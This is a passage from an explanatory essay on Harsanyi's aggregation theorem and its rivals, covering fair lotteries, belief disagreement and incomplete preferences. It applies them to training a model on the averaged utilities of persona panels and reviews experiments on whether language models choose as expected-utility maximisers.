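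The planner's behaviour is now consistent, but today's decision depends on chances that no longer exist. Epstein and Segal think this is what respecting a fair procedure involves. Someone who finds the independence axiom compelling will see it as the mistake the axiom was meant to exclude.

Harsanyi also asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be any fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Suppose an army needs one of two people, who differ only in eye colour, and drafts the one with green eyes. Before birth, either of them could have had green eyes, so in a sense they have already been through a lottery.

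Epstein and Segal agree that a natural lottery can take the place of a deliberate one, and they use the point against utilitarians. In their example, transplants are free and riskless, and one person's organ fails. Society could leave the loss where it fell, or pick a healthy person at random and force the two to swap organs. A utilitarian aggregate ranks the two options equally, because one person lacks a working organ either way. An aggregate that takes past chances into account can treat the failure as the result of a lottery that has already happened, and so rank the forced swap lower. A utilitarian could object to forced surgery for other reasons, such as the fear it would cause, but the example excludes those by stipulation.

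The weak point in this defence is that someone has to decide when the history begins. The army can draft the green-eyed person if it begins before birth, but may have to hold a lottery if it begins afterwards. Epstein and Segal show that a preference for fair chances can be consistent over time, but they leave the starting time and the initial weights open, so a hospital would still have to decide whether Ann and Bob have already had their toss.

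### Unfairness as part of the outcome

Broome proposes preferring the toss while keeping independence. Losing a fair toss is a different outcome from never having had a chance, much as getting something honestly differs from getting it dishonestly, but the table lists both as "Bob goes without". Suppose that never having had a chance lowers Bob's utility by a further 0.2. Giving the kidney to Ann then has a mean utility of 0.4, and the toss still has a mean of 0.5.

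Independence no longer requires a tie, because the possible results of the toss are now "Ann wins a fair toss" and "Bob wins a fair toss", which differ from the outcomes of simply giving the kidney to Ann or to Bob. The toss is therefore not a mixture of the two sure assignments, and the second step of the argument against the toss fails.

If every difference in an outcome's history makes it a new outcome, no set of choices can violate the independence axiom. Broome therefore distinguishes two outcomes only when it is rational to prefer one to the other. The axiom then still rules out some preferences, such as a hospital's preference for one coin over another merely because of its colour. But to apply the axiom, we now need to know which differences it is rational to care about. Diamond and Harsanyi disagreed about whether a fair chance is one of them, so the axiom can't settle their dispute.

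Including the chance in the description of an outcome also creates a technical difficulty. The theorem requires the aggregate ranking to cover every lottery over the outcomes, including one that gives "Bob goes without after an even chance" with certainty. If Bob is certain to go without, he had no even chance, so that lottery is impossible. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that outcomes need careful description, but warn that it isn't obvious how to redescribe them to fit Diamond's judgement without contradiction.

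In the calculation above, the unfairness lowers Bob's utility, so it also lowers the average. If unfairness is bad without being worse for anyone, Pareto indifference excludes it from the evaluation.

Bradley and Stefánsson explore relaxing the individual premise too. On their theory of chance-sensitive utility, people can care about chances for their own sake, so a 50% chance of a kidney may be worth more than half the value of a kidney. If that chance were worth 0.6 to each patient, the coin toss would have a total utility of 1.2, compared with 1 for giving the kidney to Ann.

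Not every alternative to expected utility has this effect. In rank-dependent utility theory, a cautious person gives the chance of a better result less weight than its probability. If Ann and Bob both square the probability, a half chance is worth 0.25 to each. The toss then has a total of 0.5, so it is worse than giving the kidney to either of them. Bradley and Stefánsson prove that when people have the same attitude to risk, an aggregate that respects their unanimous preferences favours the toss exactly when it is more averse to inequality than they are to risk.

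### A gamble that everyone prefers and someone must lose

Diamond's defenders keep the Pareto premise and give up independence. Other egalitarians keep independence and give up Pareto, because they care more about how people end up than about the chances they had. Fleurbaey, in *Assessing risky social situations*, argues that under Harsanyi's theorem, anyone who wants to include a preference for equality must choose between rationality and Pareto. Harsanyi thought that people who found his formula too inegalitarian should reject the Pareto premise, though he warned that they would often be putting equality ahead of humanitarian concerns. The forum post *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, though sympathetic to the theorem, counts the Pareto premise among the weakest parts of the argument and leans toward keeping expected utility.

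Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve challenge the premise with a case about two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will soon go blind. A stranger called Teresa can produce only one of two medicines and must give it to both children. The first would leave both with a considerable visual impairment. The second would leave one with excellent sight and the other able to make out only basic shapes close up, and each child is equally likely to get either result.

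| | Adam and Bill, if Adam is lucky | Adam and Bill, if Bill is lucky | Each child's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First medicine | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second medicine | 1 and 0.65 | 0.65 and 1 | 0.825 |

The utilities are vNM utilities, based on what an ideally rational guardian would prefer for each child. A guardian who knows only the odds prefers the second medicine, so both guardians agree. The Pareto premise then requires the aggregate to rank that medicine higher, and its mean utility of 0.825 is also higher, even though one of the children is certain to end up almost blind.

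Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that Teresa should choose the first medicine:

1. If she knew that Adam would be the lucky one, she would choose the first medicine, because sparing Bill the severe impairment matters more than the small loss in total utility.
2. If she knew that Bill would be the lucky one, she would choose it for Adam's sake.
3. She therefore knows already what she would choose with full information, and it is rational to choose that now.

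They also explain why the guardians' agreement shouldn't sway her. Suppose Teresa knew that Bill would lose but his guardian didn't. The guardian would still favour the second medicine, but Teresa couldn't justify it to Bill by pointing to his guardian's support. In the actual case she doesn't know which child will lose, but she knows that one of the guardians would object if that guardian had all the facts. The argument doesn't apply to a gamble that affects only one child, because what Teresa would choose for that child depends on how the gamble turns out.

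A utilitarian will reject the first step. Whichever child is lucky, the second medicine gives a total of 1.65 and the first gives 1.6, so a utilitarian with full information would choose the second. The principle about full information then agrees with the Pareto premise. A utilitarian can add that the guardians took the severity of the worse impairment into account when they accepted the gamble. If a severe impairment had a utility of 0.55, the gamble would be worth 0.775 to each child, and both guardians would refuse it.

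An egalitarian can reply that accepting a risk for one child isn't the same as weighing that child's loss against another child's gain. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve mostly assume this view and cite earlier arguments for it, so their case gives a utilitarian little reason to change their mind. It has more force against someone who would choose 0.8 for each child over a known outcome of 1 for one and 0.65 for the other, but also wants to respect unanimous preferences under risk. That person would sometimes have to choose an option knowing that they would have rejected it with full information, whatever happened.

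The wording of the Pareto premise is also in dispute. Under the second medicine, Adam has an expected utility of 0.825, but "the child who loses" is certain to get 0.65, and Adam may be that child. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the premise is incompletely defined and compares two ways to complete it, one of which makes it equivalent to a version of utilitarianism. Designers of a persona panel make this choice by default, because their prompts describe people by traits such as age and occupation, never as future winners or losers.

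Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle favours tossing a coin for the kidney only if having had a fair chance counts as part of the outcome. Whoever wins the toss, one patient ends up at 1 and the other at 0, so a decision-maker who looks only at final well-being should be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the kidney to Ann. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow a fair chance to count, and they accept that this might even lead Teresa to choose the second medicine if she gives only slight priority to the worse off. Anyone who wants to toss for the kidney, refuse the second medicine and follow the principle therefore needs something like Broome's redescription.

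Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also limit their conclusion to certain decision-makers. Teresa is a stranger who owns the medicine, whereas someone acting as the agent of both children might well have good reason to do what both guardians want. Their real-world example is the US Preventive Services Task Force, which decided in 2009 not to recommend routine mammograms for women in their forties. The task force judged that the expected harms modestly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman, although screening would have helped some of those who ended up worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that public officials have duties of distributive justice as well as duties to each patient. An AI system that allocates resources for a government would be in a similar position to these officials, while one that advises a single user would be closer to an agent.

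### How a model would allocate the kidney

Thought experiments like these can show that certain judgements and axioms are inconsistent, but not which of them to give up. They also rely on exactly equal claims, which a model would rarely meet. Suppose the kidney is worth 1 to the persona that stands for Ann and 0.99 to the one that stands for Bob. The mean utility is 0.5 if Ann gets it, 0.495 if Bob does, and 0.4975 in expectation if a coin toss decides. A model that maximizes mean utility will therefore give the kidney to Ann. Across 1,000 such pairs, the patients like Ann will get all 1,000 kidneys, whereas coin tosses would give them about 500. If the utilities are fitted, the difference of 0.01 might only mean that Ann's persona answered slightly more decisively.

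If the two utilities were exactly equal, the target would not determine what the model does. The model might then favour whichever patient the prompt mentions first, which would not be a fair lottery.

A researcher could teach the model to value fair chances by asking the personas about procedures as well as results. In this example, the toss would have the highest mean if losing a fair toss were just over 0.005 better for each patient than going without a chance. The personas can express such a preference only if the list of outcomes includes the two ways of losing separately. The same approach would change the choice between the medicines only if the personas minded one child ending up much worse off than the other.

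A designer could also tell the model to toss a coin whenever the means are close. That rule violates independence, as Diamond's judgement does. The model would need a record of past tosses to apply it fairly, because otherwise a patient who lost could open a new conversation and ask for another toss.

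## What remains when members disagree about facts or have incomplete preferences

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone knows the odds in every lottery, as two patients do when a coin toss decides which of them gets a kidney. But many outcomes that a researcher might put to a persona have uncertain consequences with no stated odds. For example, "a carbon tax is adopted" leaves out the later effects on employment, energy prices and emissions. Each persona has to forecast those effects, and its answer mixes the forecast with how much it cares about them.

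Much political disagreement comes from different forecasts. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, observe that everyone wants peace and prosperity but people have very different views about how to get them. They represent this with the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 framework, in which a person assigns a subjective probability to each possible state of the world and a utility to each consequence, then ranks policies by expected utility. Harsanyi's setting is the special case in which everyone has the same probabilities.

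### Agreement for opposite reasons

Suppose persona 1 wants employment to rise and persona 2 wants it to fall. Each assigns a utility of 1 to the result it wants, 0 to the opposite result, and 0.6 to the status quo, in which employment doesn't change. A carbon tax would make employment either rise or fall. Persona 1 thinks there is a 90% chance that it would rise, and persona 2 thinks there is a 90% chance that it would fall.

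| | Persona 1 | Persona 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Tax, by each persona's own forecast | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Tax, if employment rises | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tax, if employment falls | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both personas prefer the tax. But if they shared any forecast, with a probability $p$ that employment rises, the tax would have a total utility of $p+(1-p)=1$, less than the status quo's 1.2. They agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong.

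Mongin (2016) calls agreement that members reach for different reasons "spurious unanimity". He objects that the Pareto principle treats it the same as agreement based on shared reasons.

A mean-utility target can therefore depend on how the researcher words the outcomes. If the list includes "a carbon tax is adopted", both personas give it 0.9, and the target ranks it above the status quo. If the list includes only "employment rises" and "employment falls", and the researcher combines those utilities with one forecast, the tax has a mean of 0.5 and ranks below the status quo. The personas have the same preferences and beliefs in both cases. A model trained on the first target would favour the tax even if its own forecasts implied that the tax's results would have a lower mean utility than the status quo.

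### Why no compromise forecast works

A designer might hope to choose weights and a forecast that make the two calculations agree. Suppose the list includes the tax and all three employment results, and the personas rank gambles with known odds over them. Harsanyi's theorem then gives the aggregate a weighted sum of the personas' utilities, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Leaving out the constant, the tax is worth $0.9w_1+0.9w_2$. But if the aggregate also has its own probability $q$ that the tax will raise employment, the tax must be worth $qw_1+(1-q)w_2$. Setting the two equal gives

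$$(0.9-q)\,w_1+(q-0.1)\,w_2=0$$

If $q$ is strictly between persona 2's forecast of 0.1 and persona 1's forecast of 0.9, both brackets are positive, and the only non-negative weights that fit are zero for both personas. If $q$ equals one persona's forecast, the other persona's weight must be zero, so the aggregate has the same preferences and forecast as the first. Both weights can be positive only if the aggregate's forecast is below 0.1 or above 0.9. At $q=1$, persona 1 needs nine times the weight of persona 2, and the same weights would have to fit every other policy on which their forecasts differ.

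Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, prove a general result of this kind. They make three assumptions:

- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values.
- If all members have the same beliefs, the group adopts them.
- The group's decisions are always Pareto optimal, which means that no alternative is better for some members and worse for none, as each member judges it.

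Under these assumptions, the only way to combine the members' beliefs is to adopt those of one member.

In *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, Mongin (1995) considers one fixed set of members and requires both them and the aggregate to satisfy Savage's axioms. He shows that, under Pareto indifference, the aggregate's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant, and its probabilities must be a weighted sum of theirs. In most cases, an aggregate can meet both constraints only by following one member. If the members' utilities or their probabilities are independent, meaning that no member's can be built from the others', the result is some form of dictatorship. Under strong Pareto, if the members agree about something, this independence rules out any aggregate unless they have identical utilities or identical probabilities. Without independence, other solutions may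 exist.

Harsanyi's theorem covers members with identical beliefs, and aggregation is just as easy when they have different beliefs but identical utilities. For example, if two personas both assign a utility of 1 to employment rising and 0 to it not rising, and they forecast a 90% and a 50% chance of a rise, the mean of their expected utilities is 0.7. Averaging their forecasts and applying their shared utility function gives the same number.

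This still works approximately when members' tastes are similar but not identical. Nascimento shows in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if every member's utilities are within a small distance of member 1's, a weighted average of all the members' expected utilities is within the same distance of the expected utility calculated from member 1's utilities and the averaged beliefs. Conflicting forecasts therefore cause the most trouble on questions where the personas' values also conflict.

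### Averaging beliefs and utilities separately

Gilboa and colleagues argue that the impossibility results rely on too strong a Pareto condition. In their main example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. A man who thinks he will win with probability $p$ expects $p-5(1-p)$ from the duel, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than 5/6. Since both want to fight, each must believe his chance of winning is more than 5/6. One will win and the other will die, for a total utility of −4, compared with 0 if they don't fight. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society can't use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, though they don't claim that society should stop it.

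Their repair is to apply Pareto indifference only to alternatives whose outcome probabilities all members agree on. If every member is indifferent between two such alternatives, the group must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant, and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, with belief weights that add up to 1. As in Harsanyi's theorem, ruling out negative weights requires a stronger condition.

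Harsanyi's theorem gives the result for utilities directly. The result for beliefs is more surprising, since the condition doesn't specify how the group should form beliefs.

1. Take an event to which every member gives a 50% chance. Compare a bet that pays a good prize if the event happens and a bad one if it doesn't with the reverse bet. Every member is indifferent between the two bets, so the group must be indifferent as well. The group must therefore also give the event a 50% chance.
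2. Suppose each member considers two events equally likely, but the group considers the second likelier. Find a third event whose probability, for every member and for the group, is halfway between the probability that the first event happens and the probability that the second doesn't. Each member gives this third event a 50% chance, but the group gives it less, which contradicts the first step. The group's probability for an event can therefore depend only on the members' probabilities for it.
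3. Applying the same kind of mixing to other events shows that this dependence is linear, which makes the group's probability a weighted sum.

The second step needs beliefs that are fine-grained enough for such halfway events to exist, and Gilboa and colleagues assume that they are.

In the tax example, equal weights give an average forecast of 50%. The tax then has a total utility of 1, and the aggregate chooses the status quo. The personas' unanimous preference for the tax no longer counts, because they disagree about its effects. The weights for beliefs are also separate from the weights for utilities, and the theorem doesn't determine either set. A designer could weight every persona's utilities equally but give some personas' forecasts more weight than others.

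However, averaging beliefs can waste information. Suppose the tax will raise employment if and only if the revenue pays for new construction and builders can find enough workers. Persona 1 knows that the revenue will pay for construction but sees a 50% chance that builders can find enough workers. Persona 2 knows that builders can find enough workers but sees a 50% chance that the revenue will pay for construction. Each therefore puts the chance of a rise at 50%, so by the first step of the proof the aggregate must too, even though their combined knowledge makes a rise certain.

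Averaging the personas' probabilities also causes a problem when new evidence arrives, because the result depends on whether they are averaged before or after updating. Suppose two personas give a hypothesis probabilities of 90% and 10%, and then both see evidence that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true. By Bayes' rule, they move to about 95% and 18%, which average to 56%. But if their probabilities are averaged first, the same evidence moves the average from 50% to 67%.

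Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, requires a group to maximize expected utility and update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Given a minimal Pareto condition and continuity, he finds that the group must combine utilities linearly but beliefs geometrically. Combining beliefs geometrically means multiplying the members' probabilities, each raised to a power, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the example, equal powers give 50% before the evidence and 67% afterwards, as Bayes' rule requires.

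Geometric averaging generally conflicts with the condition of Gilboa and colleagues. Suppose both personas give employment a 50% chance of rising. Persona 1 gives it a 40% chance of standing still and a 10% chance of falling, and persona 2 swaps those two numbers. The geometric average gives a 56% chance of a rise, although both personas put it at 50%. A designer who wants the aggregate to learn consistently must therefore sometimes depart from a probability that all the personas share.

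The designer could instead ignore the personas' forecasts and use the model's. In the discussion under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, one participant suggests that a sufficiently capable AI could estimate probabilities better than anyone else, and that the Pareto premise could refer to what people would want if they knew those probabilities. This restores Harsanyi's setting, because everyone's preferences are then evaluated with the same beliefs. Another participant is unsure, and thinks the answer may depend on whether people start from common prior probabilities. For a persona panel, the suggestion means asking the personas only how they value consequences, and having the model forecast the consequences of each policy. That is sensible when the model's forecasts are good, but less so when people know things about their own circumstances that the model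 doesn't.

### Weaker tests for genuine agreement

Two later proposals keep part of the Pareto premise for cases in which beliefs differ. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) argue that people who trade because their tastes differ aren't making a mistake, since tastes can't be wrong, but that if people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken. The three therefore require both a unanimous preference and some single belief that, if everyone held it, would give each member a reason for that preference.

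The carbon tax fails this test because persona 1 would prefer it only if the chance of a rise were above 60%, and persona 2 only if that chance were below 40%. The duel fails too, because two men can't both have more than a 5/6 chance of winning.

Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, in *Pareto efficiency with different beliefs*, propose a criterion on which every member must prefer the option according to every member's beliefs. The first test requires only that some belief could support the agreement, even if nobody holds it. The two tests give different results if both personas value the status quo at 0.4 instead of 0.6. Under a shared forecast of 50%, each persona would then get 0.5 from the tax, so the tax passes the first test. But by persona 1's forecast, the tax gives persona 2 only 0.1, so it fails the second.

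### Giving more weight to better predictors

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, takes the opposite approach. He accepts unanimous preferences even when they depend on conflicting beliefs, and works out how an AI system must behave to satisfy them. He imagines two parties, perhaps nations, negotiating over a shared system. If they can't agree on how it should behave, they may each build their own and end up in an arms race. Each party's own estimate of the deal matters because either can refuse it.

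Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate the result with a cake in *Servant of Many Masters*. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide the cake between them. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. The robot could instead give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects a utility of $0.9\times30=27$, so both prefer this arrangement.

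No fixed pair of weights produces this policy. Suppose Alice's utility has weight $r$ and Bob's has weight $1-r$. Whatever the colour, the robot gives Alice the whole cake if $r$ is above 2/3, gives Bob the whole cake if $r$ is below 1/3, and splits the cake if $r$ is between the two. Critch and Russell check that breaking ties by colour at exactly 1/3 or 2/3 doesn't help.

To find out what does, they first show that the robot's policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises $w_A E_A+w_B E_B$ for some non-negative weights, where $E_A$ is Alice's expected utility by her own beliefs and $E_B$ is Bob's by his. Each expected utility is a sum over the things that the robot might observe. After observing $o$, the robot should therefore choose whatever maximises

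$$w_A\,P_A(o)\,E_A[U_A\mid o]+w_B\,P_B(o)\,E_B[U_B\mid o]$$

where $P_A(o)$ and $P_B(o)$ are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to $o$ in advance. In effect, each person's weight is multiplied by how strongly they predicted what happened. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, and Alice gets all of it. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal and cancel out, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights.

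Small differences in accuracy compound. Suppose one person assigns a probability of 60% to each event that occurs and another assigns 50%. If they start with equal weights, the first person's weight is about 38 times the second's after 20 observations.

Under any shared belief about the colour, the bet on the cake has a total expected utility of 30, compared with 40 from splitting it. The duel and the carbon tax follow the same pattern, so Critch's robot acts on agreement that Gilboa and colleagues would disregard. Which of them is right depends on why one accepted the Pareto premise. Someone who needs both parties' consent has to offer a deal that each finds attractive, even if they can't both be right. But personas don't negotiate, and nobody needs their consent. If the nurse persona predicts inflation badly, that is a reason to ignore its forecasts, but hardly a reason to give nurses less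 say over whether the town builds a clinic.

Critch also says that Pareto optimality isn't enough for a fair agreement, since a system that serves one party and ignores the other can be Pareto optimal. His result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice thought Bob had seen evidence she hadn't, she would want to learn from him before betting against him. The parties might also misreport their beliefs to gain influence.

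### Personas that can't compare every pair

Completeness can fail as well. A persona might have no view about whether a clinic is better than a park, but a forced choice between "A" and "B" doesn't let it say so. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) drops completeness for both the members and the group, and keeps independence, transitivity and a slightly stronger form of continuity. Preferences then correspond to a set of utility functions instead of a single one, and a member ranks one lottery at least as high as another only if every function in the member's set gives it at least as high an expected utility. The paper mentions that such sets can also describe people whose preferences are complete but only partly known. A researcher who has asked a persona a limited number of questions has this kind of partial knowledge.

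Suppose the nurse persona's utility for the park could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9, and the other utilities in the town example stay the same. The clinic's mean is 0.57, the bus line's is 0.40, and the park's is between 0.43 and 0.63. The clinic and the park rank above the bus line for every value in the nurse's range, but whether the clinic or the park ranks first depends on the value.

Danan and colleagues prove a version of Harsanyi's theorem for this setting. It assumes that the group ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever all members do. Under this assumption and a technical condition, each utility function in the group's set is a weighted sum, with non-negative weights, of one function from each member's set. The group can keep the whole range for the nurse and leave the clinic and the park unranked, or it can settle on a single value, such as 0.4, and rank all three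 projects. The group's ranking can therefore be complete even if no member's is, but the theorem doesn't determine which value to choose.

Pareto indifference alone is weaker when preferences are incomplete than in Harsanyi's setting. It lets the group use two utility functions from the same member, one with a positive weight and the other with a negative weight. The weights are also harder to identify, because changing which functions the group uses can offset a change in the weights.

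Filling in missing preferences can produce a ranking that no member supports. Suppose persona 1 gives option A a utility of 0.55 and option B 0.5. Persona 2 also gives B 0.5, but its utility for A could be anything from 0 to 0.8. If a researcher uses the midpoint, 0.4, the mean is 0.475 for A and 0.5 for B. The average then ranks B above A, although persona 1 prefers A and persona 2 has no preference between them. The theorem of Danan and colleagues allows this because the Pareto condition has no effect when a member reserves judgement.

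Kurata and Nakamura propose a remedy in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*. They add the condition that if no member ranks one lottery at least as high as another, the group must not do so either. In the example, no member ranks B at least as high as A, so the group can't. Suppose there is a pair of outcomes for which every function in every member's set ranks the same one higher. They prove that, for each way of picking one utility function from every member's set, the group's set must then include some weighted sum of the functions picked. In the example, one of these picks includes persona 2's function that gives A a utility of 0.8. Every weighted sum of the functions in that pick ranks A above B, so the group can't rank B at least as high as A.

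Their condition also preserves doubts that all members share. If all members have the same set of utility functions, the two conditions together require the group to have that set too, whereas the 2015 theorem allows the group to discard most of it. But a group that meets both conditions will often be unable to rank two outcomes, which is a drawback for a designer. A training target needs a single number for each outcome, and choosing those numbers means discarding some of the utility functions that are consistent with the personas' answers.

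### When the other premises fail or hold only roughly

Continuity is easier to give up. Suppose a persona refuses any added chance of an asteroid impact, however small, in exchange for a clinic. A single utility number can't represent that preference, but a pair of numbers can. The first number covers the impact, and the second covers everything else and only breaks ties. Pairs can still be added across personas. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas extend aggregation to members with such preferences in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019).

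Giving up independence weakens the conclusion more. Nascimento cites another result by McCarthy and colleagues, showing that a sufficiently smooth group ranking can resemble a weighted sum locally even if it violates independence and the Pareto premise. One example is the product of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities, which favours a coin toss for the kidney. When both have an expected utility of 0.5, a small gain for Ann raises the product by as much as the same gain for Bob. When Ann is at 0.9 and Bob is at 0.1, a small gain for Bob counts nine times as much. For small changes, the product works like a weighted sum, but its weights depend on how well each person is already doing. Such a result supports weighing gains and losses, but not using the same weights at every starting point.

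Some departures from expected utility rule out aggregation. Many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Danan and colleagues report an earlier finding that the impossibility can return when members are ambiguity averse, even if they all have the same beliefs.

The Pareto premise can also hold only approximately, as it probably would in a trained model. Nascimento allows violations of up to $\varepsilon$, meaning that when every member ranks one lottery at least as high as another, the aggregate's utility for the first can be at most $\varepsilon$ lower than for the second. He proves that this holds exactly when some weighted sum of the members' utilities, with non-negative weights and an added constant, is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the aggregate's utility for every lottery. For example, if a model's utilities run from 0 to 1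 and no violation exceeds 0.04, its utilities are within 0.02 of such a sum. When the list of outcomes is finite, the distance to the nearest such sum is exactly half the largest violation.

The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the range of the aggregate's utilities. In the earlier example with outcome E, the expected median rates E 1/3 higher than a lottery that all three personas consider just as good as E. That violation is as large as the median's entire range over the five outcomes. The theorem then guarantees a weighted sum within 1/6 of the median, but the constant 1/6, which ignores all three personas, is also that close.

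A small violation doesn't support a plain average either, because the nearby weighted sum could have very unequal weights. The bound also requires the personas and the aggregate to satisfy the expected-utility axioms exactly, so it doesn't cover the incoherence that experimenters have measured in language models' choices.

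## Experiments on whether language models choose as expected-utility maximisers

The individual premise is that each persona ranks lotteries by expected utility. Most of the evidence on it comes from tests of language models with no persona in the prompt. Experimenters look for cycles in a model's choices and compare the value it puts on a gamble with the values it puts on the prizes.

### Utilities from noisy choices

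Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes. They sampled each model's answers at random, usually ten times per prompt, so a model could choose the clinic over the park in eight answers and the park in two. To turn these counts into utilities, they fitted a Thurstonian model, in which an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next. Each time outcome $x$ comes up, its utility is a random draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher draw. It therefore chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\Phi(d)$, where $d$ is the gap between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the difference between the draws:

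$$d=\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}$$

Here $\Phi(d)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $d$. The Bradley–Terry model is similar but assumes the same amount of noise in every comparison. Mazeika and colleagues fit the means and variances to the recorded answers and treat each mean as the outcome's utility.

As in a Bradley–Terry fit, the noise sets the unit of the scale, so multiplying every mean and standard deviation by 10 would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Attitudes to risk play no part in setting that unit.

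Suppose a model chooses the clinic over the park 84% of the time and the park over the bus line 84% of the time. If the noise is the same in every comparison, the fitted utilities of the three projects can be 2, 1 and 0, which puts the park exactly halfway. On a vNM scale, the park is halfway only if the model is indifferent between the park and a coin toss that yields either the clinic or the bus line. A risk-averse model could choose the park over the coin toss almost every time and still give the same 84% answers about sure outcomes. Testing whether the fitted utilities equal vNM utilities therefore requires questions about lotteries.

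### Cycles and gambles

Mazeika and colleagues first tested whether models' preferences formed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They drew sets of three outcomes at random and estimated the probability that a model's choices among them were cyclic. This probability fell sharply as models got larger, to below 1% for the largest. A model that answered by coin flip would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles. The utilities fitted to models' choices also predicted choices left out of the fit, more accurately for larger models.

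The evidence on completeness is weaker, because the forced-choice format makes a model pick an option even when it can't compare the two. The experiments used decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, and larger models gave firmer and more consistent answers.

For the lottery test, they added gambles such as a 50% chance of \$100 and a 50% chance of \$0. They fitted a utility $\mu(L)$ to each lottery from the model's choices, as if it were one more outcome, and measured its distance from the expected utility of the prizes:

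$$\big|\,\mu(L)-(p_1\mu(x_1)+\dots+p_k\mu(x_k))\,\big|$$

This is the right comparison for Harsanyi's theorem because, if the distance is zero for every lottery, the fitted utilities rank lotteries by expected value, which makes them vNM utilities. In the town example, the toss between the clinic and the bus line has an expected utility of 1. If the model chooses the park over the toss 69% of the time, the toss gets a fitted utility of 0.5, so the gap is half the difference in utility between the park and the bus line.

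The average gap shrank as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues found the same trend for lotteries with no stated odds, where the model has to supply the probabilities. For instance, "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" is a lottery over the possible winners. For these lotteries, the gap had a correlation of −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam they used to measure capability.

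A correlation shows that more capable models come closer to expected utility, but it doesn't show how close the most capable ones come. A model that values most gambles correctly but overreacts to any small chance of disaster could also have a small average gap, because the list contains few disasters.

A related test suggests that the fitted utilities already include forecasts. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings, and tested whether a model values a situation according to where it is likely to lead. In larger models, the utility of a starting situation was close to the average utility of the endings, weighted by their chances. The match disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic chances, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. A persona's utility for a policy will probably also contain the model's forecast of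 the policy's effects, and this mixture of beliefs and values causes trouble when personas disagree about facts.

### When a model always answers "A"

In some comparisons, a model gives the same letter whichever order the options appear in. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no firm preference it tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpret this as indifference, which the answer format has no option for. Averaging over the two orders turns a fixed letter into a 50–50 split, and across a wide range of models this made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. In their example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were a car and \$3,000, but it took the money when the sum was \$10,000 and the car when the sum was \$1,000.

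*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) provides a cleaner check, because some of its questions have a known tie between two identical options. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models almost always picked the same letter, scoring below 0.1 on a scale where 0 means that a model always picks the same letter and 1 means that it splits its choices evenly.

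However, a model can also answer with the same letter in both orders because its preferences are incomplete. If GPT-4o were indifferent between the car and \$3,000, it should prefer \$3,100 to the car, because it presumably prefers \$3,100 to \$3,000. If it still answered "A" in both orders at \$2,900, \$3,000 and \$3,100, it would have no exact rate of exchange between cars and money, so its preferences would be incomplete. The sums of \$1,000 and \$10,000 are too far apart to distinguish indifference from incompleteness. Averaging over orders gives a 50–50 split in both cases, so a fitted utility can hide incomplete preferences.

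### Small improvements

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models respond consistently to improvements in an outcome. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, by varying one relevant property. A separate model, GPT-5.5, judged the versions, and they kept the 100 sets for which its judgements reliably agreed on the order. The models under test then compared every version with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times.

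If a better version is always at least as likely as a worse one to beat a given statement, the seven win rates never fall as the versions improve. The table shows how often this held for three sizes of GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning (working through the question in writing before answering).

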